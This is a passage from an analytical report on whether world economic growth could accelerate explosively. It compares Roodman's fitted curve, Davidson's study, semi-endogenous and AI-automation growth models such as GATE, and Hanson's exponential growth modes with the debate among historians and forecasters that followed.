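| 2079 | 5.9 | 11 | 2090 |

The later the loop restarts, the shorter the wait, because the economy is larger by then. But Roodman's date of 2047 appears only in the row where the loop was already running in 2019. The other restart years are arbitrary, and the GWP series gives no reason to choose one over another.

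Taken literally, the strong version of the objection goes too far, because the curve carries some information about how long an explosion would take once the loop was running again. But the objection seems right about the arrival of AI. If AI is what restarts the loop, the curve describes only what happens after AI arrives.

Even the waiting times are rough, because they depend on two assumptions. The first is that growth jumps to the curve's rate as soon as the loop restarts, as if the economy immediately had as many AI workers as it could support. The second is that a loop running through AI would be as strong as the old one, and Davidson gives several reasons why its strength might differ. AI systems can be copied, while people take decades to raise and educate. An artificial mind might need far more resources than a human one, or far fewer. People may not want machines to do some tasks.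 Returns to research might also diminish at a different rate when AI systems do it.

The fitted numbers also reflect more than the loop, including the growing share of workers who do research, better education, and the new institutions that appeared around the industrial revolution. Some of these changes could only happen once. So the weak version is a little too strong in using the curve as a guide to the size of an AI-driven acceleration, which the curve could overestimate or underestimate.

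The claim that acceleration is possible is much better supported, and it hardly depends on the equation. Growth rose from a small fraction of 1% a year to about 3%, whether smoothly or in a few jumps. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson argues that without a deeper understanding of what drives growth, it would be strange to rule out further increases. Karnofsky uses the history in the same limited way. He argues that growth has not been constant over thousands of years, so transformative AI would not break a pattern of constant growth and does not need exceptionally strong evidence on that ground.

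### Can a forecast do without a cause?

Defenders of the curve can reply that people can forecast events without knowing what will cause them. An insurer can predict roughly how many houses in a city will burn down next year without knowing how any of the fires will start. Roodman makes a similar point about growth, noting that each earlier slowdown ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. Roodman also invokes Occam's razor against the extra assumption that this pattern has ended for good.

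This reply denies premise 4, that the curve assumes the loop is running. It treats the curve as a summary of everything that has sped growth up or slowed it down, including the interruptions. The next acceleration might then come from AI or from something nobody has thought of, and the curve would cover either.

The insurer's method works because there are thousands of houses and because conditions change little from one year to the next. If every household in the city replaced its open fire with central heating, a sensible insurer would stop relying on the old figures. The demographic transition is a similar change. The earlier slowdowns aren't a good guide to how long its effects will last, because they happened when a richer economy still meant a larger population. There is also only one global demographic transition to learn from, and it is still under way.

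So the reply gives some reason to expect that growth might speed up again from an unknown cause, which is enough for the weak version, but it doesn't support a date around 2047 in particular. To defend that date, one would need evidence of how long interruptions like the present one usually last, and there are no completed cases to measure.

### Does the theory behind the curve answer the objection?

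Roodman replies more specifically that the curve is more than a summary of the past because it is rooted in standard growth theory. Roodman's larger model includes falling fertility, and its simulated economy can still explode. In that model, as technology improves, a given amount of output adds fewer people but more skills. This amounts to denying premise 2, since the loop may have survived the demographic transition, with growth now coming from better-educated people instead of more numerous ones.

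That is a fair challenge to an argument based only on the number of people. A million engineers probably have more useful ideas about engines than a million people who never went to school. But fertility falls only slightly in Roodman's example. With the paper's illustrative numbers, each time technology doubles, a given amount of output adds only about 7% fewer people. Output growth easily outweighs this, so population in the simulation eventually explodes along with everything else. In the real world, births per woman halved in 65 years and population growth slowed. Davidson's premise is that the loop stopped, but the simulation only weakens it a little.

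The theory also tends to support premise 4. Given the American evidence about research, the theory's condition for explosive growth holds only if population responds to output, which no longer seems to happen.

Anyone who denies premise 2 must also explain why the world economy is growing more slowly than the curve implies. If the loop never broke, growth should already be about 7% a year, the rate the curve gives for an economy of this size, which is more than twice the actual rate. A defender could attribute the gap to a long run of bad luck, but Davidson's account predicts slower growth without assuming bad luck.

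## Causal growth models as the alternative

Davidson uses growth theory to explain the slowdown, and economists who project world output to 2100 generally use models based on that theory rather than a fitted curve. These models can allow for a change in what drives growth, such as the demographic transition or AI systems that do research.

### Technology that improves at an assumed rate

A common version of Solow's model is

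Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α).

Y is output, K is the stock of machines and buildings, L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. The exponent α measures how much extra capital raises output. At a typical value of 0.35, doubling the machines while keeping the same workers raises output by only 27% but doubles wear and tear. As capital builds up, replacing worn-out equipment takes a growing share of investment, and growth stops unless L or A keeps rising.

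Solow's model doesn't explain either of them. If technology improves by 1.3% a year, output per worker eventually grows at 2% a year (1.3% divided by 0.65), because some of the extra output is invested in more machines. A country that saves more becomes richer, but its growth eventually returns to the same 2%.

Davidson found that most published projections of world output to 2100 use this kind of model. They usually assume that technology improves at a constant rate and often take the number of workers from United Nations projections. The model treats machines causally, but its long-run growth rate is extrapolated from the past century.

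### Why steady growth needs ever more researchers

In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a model that explains technology as the product of research:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ.

L now stands for the number of researchers, and δ sets the scale. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers produces less than twice as much new technology, perhaps because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects further progress. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones and negative if people find the easy ideas first. Economists call the model semi-endogenous when φ is below 1, because it explains technology but still takes population growth as given.

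Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ · L^λ · A^(φ−1). This stays constant only if L^λ grows exactly as fast as A^(1−φ). If the number of researchers grows at rate n and technology at rate g, that means λn = (1−φ)g, so

g = λn / (1−φ).

If λ is 1, φ is −1 and the number of researchers grows by 2.6% a year, technology grows by 2.6% / 2 = 1.3% a year. As calculated above, that rate gives 2% growth in output per worker.

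| Years from start | Researchers (start = 1) | Technology (start = 1) | Growth of technology | Growth if researchers had stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 53 | 4 | 2 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 107 | 16 | 4 | 1.3% | 0.3% |

Once technology has doubled, keeping it growing at the same rate takes four times as many researchers. This matches the main fact Davidson wants a theory to explain, that the number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years while income per person has grown at a constant rate.

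Putting a larger share of the population into research raises growth only for a while. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) adds a research sector to a Solow-type model and finds that saving and research effort mainly determine how rich an economy becomes, while population growth determines how fast it grows in the long run. If population growth slows this century, as the United Nations expects, growth in income per person should slow too. Davidson considers near-stagnation highly plausible for this reason.

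### One framework for both eras

The same research equation produces acceleration if output determines population. In Kremer's farming economy, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people, so population is proportional to A^3. If a fixed share of people have ideas, L is proportional to A^3 as well. Putting that into the growth rate of technology gives

g ∝ A^(3λ + φ − 1).

With λ at 1 and φ at −1, the exponent is 1, so the growth rate doubles whenever technology doubles. Once higher output no longer leads to larger families, n no longer depends on A, and growth settles at λn/(1−φ). Growth differs between the two eras because population responds differently to output, while the equation for research stays the same.

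Jones built a full model along these lines in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001). In Davidson's summary, people in the model have fewer children once they are rich enough, and the economy then behaves much like the semi-endogenous model above. Jones also had to include improvements in institutions that promote innovation, such as property rights, to explain why living standards rose so suddenly after thousands of years of little change.

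Scott Alexander's essay, which dates the worldwide end of the acceleration to 1960, explains the Industrial Revolution without that second cause. He argues that total output stayed on its old accelerating path through the Industrial Revolution, but began to grow faster than people could have children, so the surplus went into higher incomes. This explanation is simpler, but Roodman's fitted model, which also assumes smooth acceleration, underpredicts nineteenth-century growth. That favours Jones's view that something else changed too.

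Jones designed the model to reproduce known facts, so its fit to them is weak evidence that it is right. Unlike the fitted curve, it can also account for growth after 1900. Davidson trusts the general mechanism but is wary of relying too much on complex models of this type.

### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems can do every job, including research, and that factories can build more of them. Let X be the combined stock of AI workers and other machines. Doubling X doubles output, so output is A · X. If people reinvest a fixed share s of output, and we ignore wear and tear, the stock grows at the rate

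n = s · A · X / X = s · A.

In Jones's model, n depends on how many children people have, but here it rises with technology. A higher n speeds up research, which improves technology further, so growth accelerates for any value of φ, however quickly ideas get harder to find.

For example, suppose that λ is 1, φ is −1, and the AI workforce is already on this accelerating path and growing by 10% a year. Its growth rate reaches 20% after 15 years and 40% after another 7.5 years. These equations also lead to a singularity, in this case after 30 years.

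Land, energy or minerals could hold this process back. Let μ be the share of output that depends on resources nobody can make more of, so that output is A · X^(1−μ). The stock now grows at s · A · X^(−μ), and this rate rises only if technology grows more than μ times as fast as X. Since technology tends to grow at λn/(1−φ) while X grows at n, the condition for acceleration is

λ / (1−φ) > μ.

The same condition applies to Kremer's farming economy, with people in place of AI systems and land as the scarce resource. The result depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Roodman estimates from American data that each time the level of technology doubles, a given amount of research spending adds only an eighth as much technology as before, which corresponds to φ = −3. The table takes λ as 1 and compares φ = −3 with the milder value used so far.

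| Economy | Share of scarce resources (μ) | φ = −1 | φ = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, where output supports more people | 0.33 | accelerates | does not accelerate |
| AI workers, where few resources are scarce | 0.10 | accelerates | accelerates |

The AI economy easily meets the condition for accelerating growth if scarce resources matter as little as the table assumes. But if ideas had been as hard to find as the American estimate implies, growth would not have accelerated in the farming economy, which is supposed to be the historical precedent. Either ideas were easier to find in the past, or land limited production less than Kremer assumed.

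Several papers from 2026 study a narrower loop in which AI improves only AI software and the amount of hardware stays fixed. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), research labour is the number of chips multiplied by how efficiently the software uses them. Because hardware can't grow, the condition is much stricter, requiring λ/(1−φ) to be above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) works through a case that meets it. Software quality takes 4.5 months to double the first time, and each later doubling takes about 24% less time than the one before. Its growth rate rises tenfold in about the first year and a half after AI fully automates the research.

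The evidence does not settle whether software research meets this condition. *GATE* (2025), a technical paper from the research institute Epoch AI, reviews the estimates. Measured by researchers' labour, the ratio is around 1.25, just enough to meet it. But the paper assumes that doubling a research budget buys much less than twice the labour, and its default values put the ratio at about 0.44 when measured by spending. Which figure applies depends partly on how cheaply AI labour could expand.

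Partial automation makes the condition harder to meet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) multiplies the return to research by two terms, which measure how much research effort rises when AI improves and how much AI improves when algorithms become more efficient. Progress sustains its own acceleration only if the product is above 1. If the return is 1.25 but a 1% improvement in AI raises research effort by only 0.5%, the product is about 0.6 even if the last term is 1.

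### Davidson's three accounts

Davidson (2021) asks whether growth could reach 30% a year by 2100 and compares three accounts. The "standard story" extends the steady growth of the past 150 years. The "explosive growth story" extends the longer-run acceleration, and Roodman's fitted model gives a median of 2043 for the first year of 30% growth, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. Under the "ignorance story", we trust neither extrapolation and accept that growth may rise again.

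Davidson thinks we can predict growth better with economic theory than without it. He is about 75% confident that population growth ultimately explains the recent steady growth in income per person, which leads him to expect growth to slow without advanced AI. In models based on this explanation, AI that can replace workers leads to explosive growth.

Davidson also reaches that second conclusion without relying on ancient history. In models of the modern economy, extra capital soon stops helping because there aren't enough workers to use it. If every worker already has a laptop, for example, buying more laptops eventually achieves nothing. AI could do the workers' jobs, and investment could then keep raising output. Davidson finds that many standard models predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour easily enough.

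He gives a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time for explosive growth this century, and a chance of more than a third that it would then cause such growth. Multiplying these gives a chance of more than 10% that explosive growth happens this century. The second estimate isn't higher because regulation, slow physical experiments, scarce materials or essential tasks that AI can't do might hold growth back.

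Economists in a survey Davidson cites were much more confident that growth would stay slow. On average they expected income per person to grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, and every one put at least a 90% chance on growth below 5%. Davidson discounts this somewhat because they were shown growth figures only for the twentieth century, weren't asked about explosive growth, and rated their own expertise at only about 6 out of 10. These are fair criticisms, but they don't show that better-informed economists would agree with him.

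Ben Garfinkel, one of the study's outside reviewers, disagreed that new ideas were the main driver of growth before the Industrial Revolution. If he is right, the long acceleration is a poor precedent for AI, though the argument from modern growth models still stands. Another reviewer, the economist Anton Korinek, suggested that a virtual economy of AI systems might grow by 30% a year while the human economy it trades with does not. Measured GWP growth could then be a poor guide to how much had changed because of AI.

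### Models of AI and growth since 2025

Davidson's figures combine judgements about many models. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead simulates the whole chain from investment in AI to economic growth. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase "effective compute", the number of calculations available, adjusted for better software. More effective compute lets AI do more of the tasks people now do. This raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. An imaginary planner divides spending between consumption and investment to make people as well off as possible over time.

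In the simulations, economic growth during automation is between 2 and 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. AI becomes able to do most tasks within two decades, even under cautious assumptions about research. Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, were surprised by how early growth accelerates. Growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it reaches 30% when AI has automated about 50–70% of them.

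The default settings also produce results that Potlogea and Ho don't believe. World growth reaches 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely, and the optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about fifty times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. They then added investor uncertainty, developers who earn only part of the benefit of their research, and workers who can't change jobs. Growth still reached 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation. They worry that adding more obstacles until the results looked reasonable would amount to choosing the answer in advance.

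The result depends heavily on how much the remaining human tasks hold back the rest. A restaurant with robot cooks still serves meals slowly if one person has to carry every plate. GATE represents this with a parameter ρ, which is more negative when tasks depend more on one another. If AI does a share f of tasks in unlimited quantities and people do the others as before, the total labour input is multiplied by (1 − f)^(1/ρ). The table uses GATE's default value of ρ and the most restrictive value it allows.

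| Share of tasks done by AI | Total labour input at ρ = −0.65 (start = 1) | Total labour input at ρ = −5 (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 1.15 |
| 90% | 35 | 1.6 |
| 99% | about 1,200 | 2.5 |
| 100% | unlimited | unlimited |

At the restrictive value, automating 99% of tasks has less effect than automating half of them at the default value. At either value, the effect becomes unlimited only when every task is automated.

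Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build their forecasts around this problem. They first estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating further tasks in 1950, the country would have lost 87% of its productivity growth from then to 2023, even if the existing machines had kept improving. Automation on that scale did not make growth accelerate, partly because people still did the remaining tasks and got better at them only slowly.

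Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, letting automation speed up research and research speed up automation. If AI continues the pattern of the private business sector, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead starts to behave like the computer sector, where automation has been much faster, incomes become infinite around 2060. The forecasts depend on unusual data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated and when, and they describe the numbers as preliminary.

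Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of these limiting tasks, so the largest gains will come late. Potlogea and Ho think economists overrate such bottlenecks. They disagree with Jones about how easily the economy can work around the tasks that AI can't do. Data from a period when people still did many essential tasks can only partly resolve this disagreement.

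### Where the date comes from

These models describe what follows once AI can replace researchers and other workers, but the arrival of that AI is largely an assumption. Davidson's 2021 study cited three sources for the chance that AI would match people's abilities by 2080. His earlier study of comparable technologies gave about 15%. A survey of AI practitioners gave about 30% or 60%, depending on how the question described full automation, and Cotra's estimate from computing power was about 70%. If such AI had a one-third chance of causing explosive growth, the overall chance would range from 5% to 23%, depending only on which estimate is used.

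GATE gets closer to predicting a date, because it calculates how quickly effective compute will grow. But one of its inputs is the amount of compute that would let AI do every task. The default, taken from Cotra's work, is 10^36.5 calculations for training a single system, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25. On the trend the paper cites, training runs grow about 100,000-fold per decade. At that pace they would reach the bottom of the range around 2040 and the top in the mid-2050s, or sooner if better software reduced the number of calculations needed. The model also assumes that enough compute will eventually automate every task. If no amount of compute could automate some essential task, there might be no date to calculate.

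Epoch AI accordingly calls GATE's results "conditional forecasts" and says they are not its own predictions. In this report's terms, they are projections, as are the results of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations. Those results differ mainly because one simulation assumes that AI will continue past patterns and the other assumes that it will break with them.

Researchers have begun to replace the assumed date with something they can measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that earlier papers start from the full automation of AI research, and instead bases its own conditions on how fast AI is automating that research now. This is an improvement because new evidence can correct the estimate within months. But getting a date from the current speed still requires an assumption about whether and how that speed will change. That assumption is also an extrapolation,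 though it is about AI itself rather than long-run economic output.

Economists can also look for signs of an approaching growth explosion in economic data. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) argues that whether one occurs depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. Across 89 kinds of goods and services from 1929 to 2012, Americans generally spent a smaller share of their money on things that had become relatively cheaper. This suggests that cheap computing will not take over the economy through consumers' choices alone. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. The test is useful for the next few years, but its data end before modern AI, and a singularity would depend on what AI can replace in production.

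### How models produce steady growth

The standard forecast of steady growth also depends on convenient assumptions. In the research equation, a fixed number of researchers can sustain steady growth only if φ is exactly 1. If φ is slightly lower, growth fades away, and if it is slightly higher, technology becomes infinite in finite time. Davidson cites a proof by the economist Jakub Growiec that a wide class of growth models needs a similarly exact condition to produce constant growth.

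Semi-endogenous models allow any φ below 1, but they need the population to grow at a constant rate forever, which almost nobody expects. In 2020 the economist Pietro Peretto proposed a model that avoids this problem. In it, faster progress attracts new firms, which spread research spending more thinly until growth is steady again. Davidson takes this seriously as a sign that markets might stabilise growth, but finds two of the model's implications hard to believe: that the number of firms must grow faster than the population, and that a ban on new firms would lead to infinite output.

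Even the assumption that research leads to smooth growth may be wrong. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* shows that innovation can rise and fall in repeated cycles without outside shocks, though it shows this only for particular equations.

Modellers of explosive growth make choices for convenience too. GATE leaves out AI's effect on technologies other than computing, partly because including it could make consumption infinite, which the method for choosing the planner's spending can't easily handle. This omission probably makes GATE's projected growth too slow. GATE also assumes that AI can replace people without extra equipment, such as robots, which probably makes projected growth too fast.

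Davidson found it harder than expected to explain why growth should stay exponential, and now thinks the past century's growth was more likely a transition than a permanent state. That is a reason to take both acceleration and stagnation seriously, but we can't infer from it which will come first or when.

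## Growth as a few separate episodes

Davidson and Jones explain the farming era and the modern era with the same equation for research. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reports that most prominent economic historians instead see the Industrial Revolution as a break, when some barrier fell or some new feedback began. On this view, growth has changed pace two or three times for different reasons, and a smooth curve through the whole record doesn't describe any single underlying process. The singularity date then means little, and a forecaster has to estimate when growth will next change pace.

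### Hanson's exponential modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, turned this idea into a model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he drafted in 1998 and revised in 2000. The model uses 54 estimates of world output from 2 million BCE to 2000, measured by the number of people each year's output could support at subsistence.

Hanson treats the economy as a sum of sectors, each growing exponentially at its own fixed rate. A fast-growing sector can stay too small to notice for a long time and then quickly become most of the economy. Suppose farms produce 1,000 units a year and double their output every 900 years, while workshops produce 1 unit and double every 15 years. After 75 years the workshops make up only 3% of the total, but after about 150 years they overtake the farms. Total growth has by then risen from under 0.1% a year to over 2%,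 although neither sector's growth rate has changed.

Hanson fitted the model by finding the starting sizes and growth rates that brought the total closest to the 54 estimates. He compared logarithms, so that a 10% error counted the same in 5000 BCE as in 2000. With four sectors, the average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004.

One of the four sectors, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious era and seemed to be there only to make the Industrial Revolution gradual enough. Hanson therefore preferred a version with three sectors and a more flexible way of combining them:

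output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a),

where x is the old sector and y the new one. If a is 1, this is ordinary addition. If a is large, output is close to whichever sector is larger, so the switch between them is sharp. If a is near zero, the switch is very slow. The fit gave 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson suggests that hunters and farmers competed for the same land, whereas industry and farming helped each other.

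| Mode | Doubling time | Starts to dominate | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

The odd-looking date of 2020 for industry follows from the slow switch between modes. In this version, the world economy was still partway between the two modes in 2000, and growth would keep rising towards about 12% a year. When the two sectors are equal, as they are in 2020 in this model, total growth is the average of their rates, or about 5.5% a year. Actual growth has stayed near 3%, so Hanson's preferred model overpredicts present growth, as Roodman's curve does.

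### From two transitions to a third

Hanson then asks what would happen if the next transition resembled the earlier ones. Farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 145 times as fast as farming. He adds a third, more speculative speed-up, from the growth of animal brains to human hunting. In the fossil record, the largest brains doubled in size roughly every 34 million years before human hunters appeared. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The four-sector version gives a range from under three weeks to four years.

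To estimate when the industrial mode will end, Hanson assumes that it will last for as many doublings as some earlier mode did. The estimate depends on which earlier mode he chooses, which version of the model he uses, and whether he counts doublings of the whole economy or only of the leading sector.

| Version and what repeats | Dates copied from earlier economic modes | Date copied from brain growth |
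|---|---|---|
| Four sectors, growth of world output | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| Three sectors, growth of world output | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| Three sectors, growth of the leading sector | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

These ten dates span two centuries, and three of them had passed before Hanson finished the paper. He concludes that a much faster mode is likely within the next century, if faster modes are possible.

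Hanson also refitted both versions using only data up to 1900. The four-sector version predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-sector version predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the arrival of the industrial mode at 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time barely changed. Hanson infers that the model is worse at predicting when a growth mode arrives than how fast it grows, which limits its use for dating transformative AI.

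His published estimates also changed. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, the June 1998 message in which Hanson announced the work, predicted the new mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. The abstract of the final version puts it within a century, with a doubling time of days, and says the data only "weakly" suggest it. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Hanson counts nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry. By that count a transition is already overdue, though the comparison with brain growth would put it around 2075.

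### Irregular eras under a ceiling

Garfinkel, who later reviewed Davidson's study, calls Hanson's model the neatest alternative to the accelerating curve but doubts that growth within each era was as regular as the model implies. He thinks it more likely that growth before modern times was too irregular for any simple equation to describe, and that economies faced a rough limit on how fast they could grow, which the agricultural and industrial revolutions raised.

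Garfinkel treats growth as separate episodes because its sources seem to have differed in each era. Among foragers, changes in population may have come mostly from human evolution and climate. Farming societies grew by clearing land, spreading better crops and keeping more draught animals. A large share of China's growth between 200 and 1800, for example, came from a fast-ripening rice, American crops and newly reclaimed land. Organised research played almost no part until the modern era.

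A limited energy supply plausibly set the ceiling. Before coal, nearly all power came from plants, which people ate, burned or fed to animals. Wind and water helped, but nobody could store a waterwheel's power or send it elsewhere. However many inventors a country had, the energy available to each worker could rise only so far. Fossil fuels removed that limit, but a data series of total output alone would show only the faster growth, not its cause.

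The historian Robert Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution, as Garfinkel summarises it, is similar. Expanding trade made English wages unusually high, so machines that saved labour were worth inventing. England also had cheap coal to run them. Manufacturing and trade spread literacy and numeracy, and eventually further invention sustained growth. If any of these steps had been missing, the take-off might have come much later or somewhere else.

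The Industrial Revolution's start in Britain is hard to explain with a theory based on the number of inventors. China had roughly 30 times as many people and was similarly advanced, but Garfinkel notes that historians usually credit it with negligible technological progress in the same period. Kremer's answer, that ideas spread across the world, explains why small countries can be rich, but not why so many of the new ideas came from one small country. More recently, South Korea's economy has at times grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's, so bad institutions alone can hold growth far below what is possible.

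### Regional spurts in the radiocarbon record

World totals for the ancient past are too unreliable to settle the matter, so Garfinkel turned to archaeology. Researchers collect radiocarbon dates for charcoal, bones and other remains from a region, and treat the number of dates from each century as a rough measure of how many people lived there. In many regions, these counts show a short burst of rapid growth, which the researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming. The bursts come in different millennia in different places, so the world total could rise gradually even if no single region's population did.

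A team led by Stephen Shennan of University College London gathered more than 13,500 dates for Neolithic Europe and sorted them into 12 regions. According to EARTH Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe*, the team found large swings in population after farming arrived, though many scholars had expected farming to smooth them out. *Addressing the intensity of changes in the prehistoric population dynamics*, a 2024 study of early farmers in what is now Serbia, examines two possible bursts of growth between about 6250 and 5300 BCE. During the first, the population grew faster than the estimated average for the continent.

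Another radiocarbon study, *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, finds that human populations grew by about 0.04% a year over most of the past 12,000 years, and that societies taking up farming grew no faster than foragers living at the same time. At that rate population doubles in about 1,700 years, so these foragers were growing some 130 times as fast as Hanson's hunting mode. If the finding is right, farming brought local bursts of growth but did not by itself move humanity from a slow mode to a fast one.

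Roodman called the radiocarbon research his favourite part of Garfinkel's paper. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose ideas Scott Alexander's essay drew on, gave it little weight. When people change how they live, they also leave different remains, so the number of dated remains can jump without a jump in population. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data can't distinguish between the two views.

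### Many causes and many parameters

Christiano's main objection was that a sudden break would require many causes of growth to change together, and he saw no good explanation of why they would. Garfinkel had listed seven ways in which farming economies differed from industrial ones, including energy, transport, education, financial institutions and attitudes to commerce. If each of the seven raises growth and changes at its own time, growth rises gradually. Christiano found a break more believable for the start of farming, because farming can overtake foraging as a source of food.

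Garfinkel replied that historians generally believe the changes clustered in the same few centuries, and that accounts like Allen's link them in a causal chain. But he conceded that growth had sped up before the nineteenth century, and that coal mattered little until then. Christiano answered that a forecaster would most want to explain this earlier acceleration.

British figures support him. In the comments on a later essay, *Phase Transitions and AGI*, Christiano cited estimates that Britain's total output grew by 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and by 2% a year from then until the early twentieth century. At 0.6%, output doubles in a little over a century, already far faster than in Hanson's farming mode. Ege Erdil, who wrote the essay, had thought the case for a sharp break very strong. He accepted that the figures favoured a smoother model and said the picture was less clear than he had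 believed.

Christiano also argues that a model with more adjustable numbers should start with a lower probability. Roodman's model has four such numbers and Hanson's has eight. If each number can take ten values, Roodman's model has 10,000 versions and Hanson's has 100 million. If the two models start out equally likely, the same probability is spread over 10,000 times as many versions of Hanson's. For the models to remain equally likely, the best version of Hanson's must therefore make the observed data 10,000 times as probable as the best version of Roodman's does, unless many other versions of Hanson's model fit nearly as well.

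The argument works well against Hanson's equations but less well against Garfinkel, who doesn't propose an equation. Garfinkel thinks it would be surprising if one variable and a few fixed numbers captured ten thousand years of history, and he considers what historians know about the period at least as important as simplicity. Christiano replies that this amounts to admitting ignorance, and that an ignorant forecaster should think growth might speed up again. Their conclusions are closer than their arguments suggest, since Christiano describes his conclusion from growth history as "maybe, maybe not" and looks to technology itself for anything more definite.

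### Episodes that end in a singularity

Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that all of them are over. He objects to Hanson's model on theoretical grounds. Every sector in it grows at a fixed rate from the beginning, so industry must already have existed among our ancestors 2 million years ago, on a scale too small to measure. Taken literally, this is absurd, because a sector that doubles every 15 years grows about a thousandfold every 150 years, and the industrial sector in 1300 would therefore have produced less than one person needs to live. Hanson does suggest a better mechanism, in which a new mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, but the fitted equations don't include it.

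Roodman also points out that dividing growth into separate episodes does not remove the infinity. Suppose each new mode lasts for ten doublings and doubles output 150 times as fast as the one before. If the next mode has a doubling time of two weeks, it lasts 20 weeks. The mode after that lasts about a day, and the one after that about nine minutes. Output grows a thousandfold in each mode, and the durations add up to little more than 20 weeks, so output becomes infinite within five months of the first transition.

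Hanson thought it unreasonable to expect an infinite series of growth modes, and he expected the series to reach physical limits within a few decades. He later extended the pattern by one step in the blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, where the next mode lasts only about a year before something else changes. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow a regular pattern, but if they do, he considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess.

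Roodman is right that the episodic view allows for an explosion, but the explosion's date would depend almost entirely on when the first transition comes.

### The wait for the next episode

Erdil tried to estimate the wait in *Phase Transitions and AGI*, which he wrote in 2022 for a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. He took from Hanson that hunting lasted 8.9 doublings of output and farming 7.5, and assumed that industry has lasted at least 10. He then supposed that a transition is equally likely in every doubling, at a rate nobody knows, and let the three figures determine which rates are plausible. The chance that the industrial era lasts for more than d further doublings works out as

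(26.4 / (26.4 + d))².

The 26.4 is the sum of the three figures, and the exponent is 2 because only two eras have ended. More completed eras would raise the exponent and narrow the range.

Erdil also tried a distribution with a heavier tail, in which very long eras are more common. The table shows results for both distributions, using his figures and counting each doubling as 20 years.

| Further doublings | Years | Chance of a transition by then | Same, with the heavier tail |
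|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 14% | 5% |
| 5 | 100 | 29% | 10% |
| 10 | 200 | 47% | 17% |
| 20 | 400 | 68% | 25% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 88% | 36% |

With the first distribution, the middle 80% of the probability runs from about 30 to 1,100 years, and the median is 11 further doublings, or a little over two centuries. With the heavier-tailed distribution, the median is about 175 doublings. Erdil prefers the first because so many doublings are probably physically impossible. That is a sensible reason, but it comes from physics rather than from the two past eras.

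Both calculations also assume that another transition will come eventually. Garfinkel thinks a forecaster who knew only that growth had jumped twice should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. If that chance were 60%, the 14% in the table would fall to about 8%. A reader of Hanson's blog post *Testing My Growth Model* complained that most people would be dead before they could check a prediction of "within a century or so". Based on Erdil's figures, even that timeframe is more precise than the historical record supports.

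The absence of any sign of a transition is only weak evidence that one isn't coming soon. Erdil estimates that past transitions became visible less than half a doubling time ahead, which today would mean less than ten years' notice. For example, he notes that industry was not growing unusually fast in 1400.

A forecaster can still reach an early date by adding evidence about AI. A 14% chance of a transition within two doublings is odds of about 1 to 6. To raise that chance to 50%, the evidence would have to be about six times as probable if a transition were that close as if it were not. Erdil judged in 2022 that progress in AI fell far short of that. New results in AI could overturn this judgement within a few years, but the number of completed growth eras will stay at two until the next transition happens.

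## Whether the data single out one curve

Hanson and Roodman fitted very different curves to much the same historical data. The data can favour one curve over the other only if the early figures are informative enough, and most of those figures trace back to a single popular atlas.

### Where the early figures come from

Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers, published the *Atlas of World Population History* with Richard Jones in 1978. Kremer and Roodman both used its population figures for 10,000 BCE to 1900.

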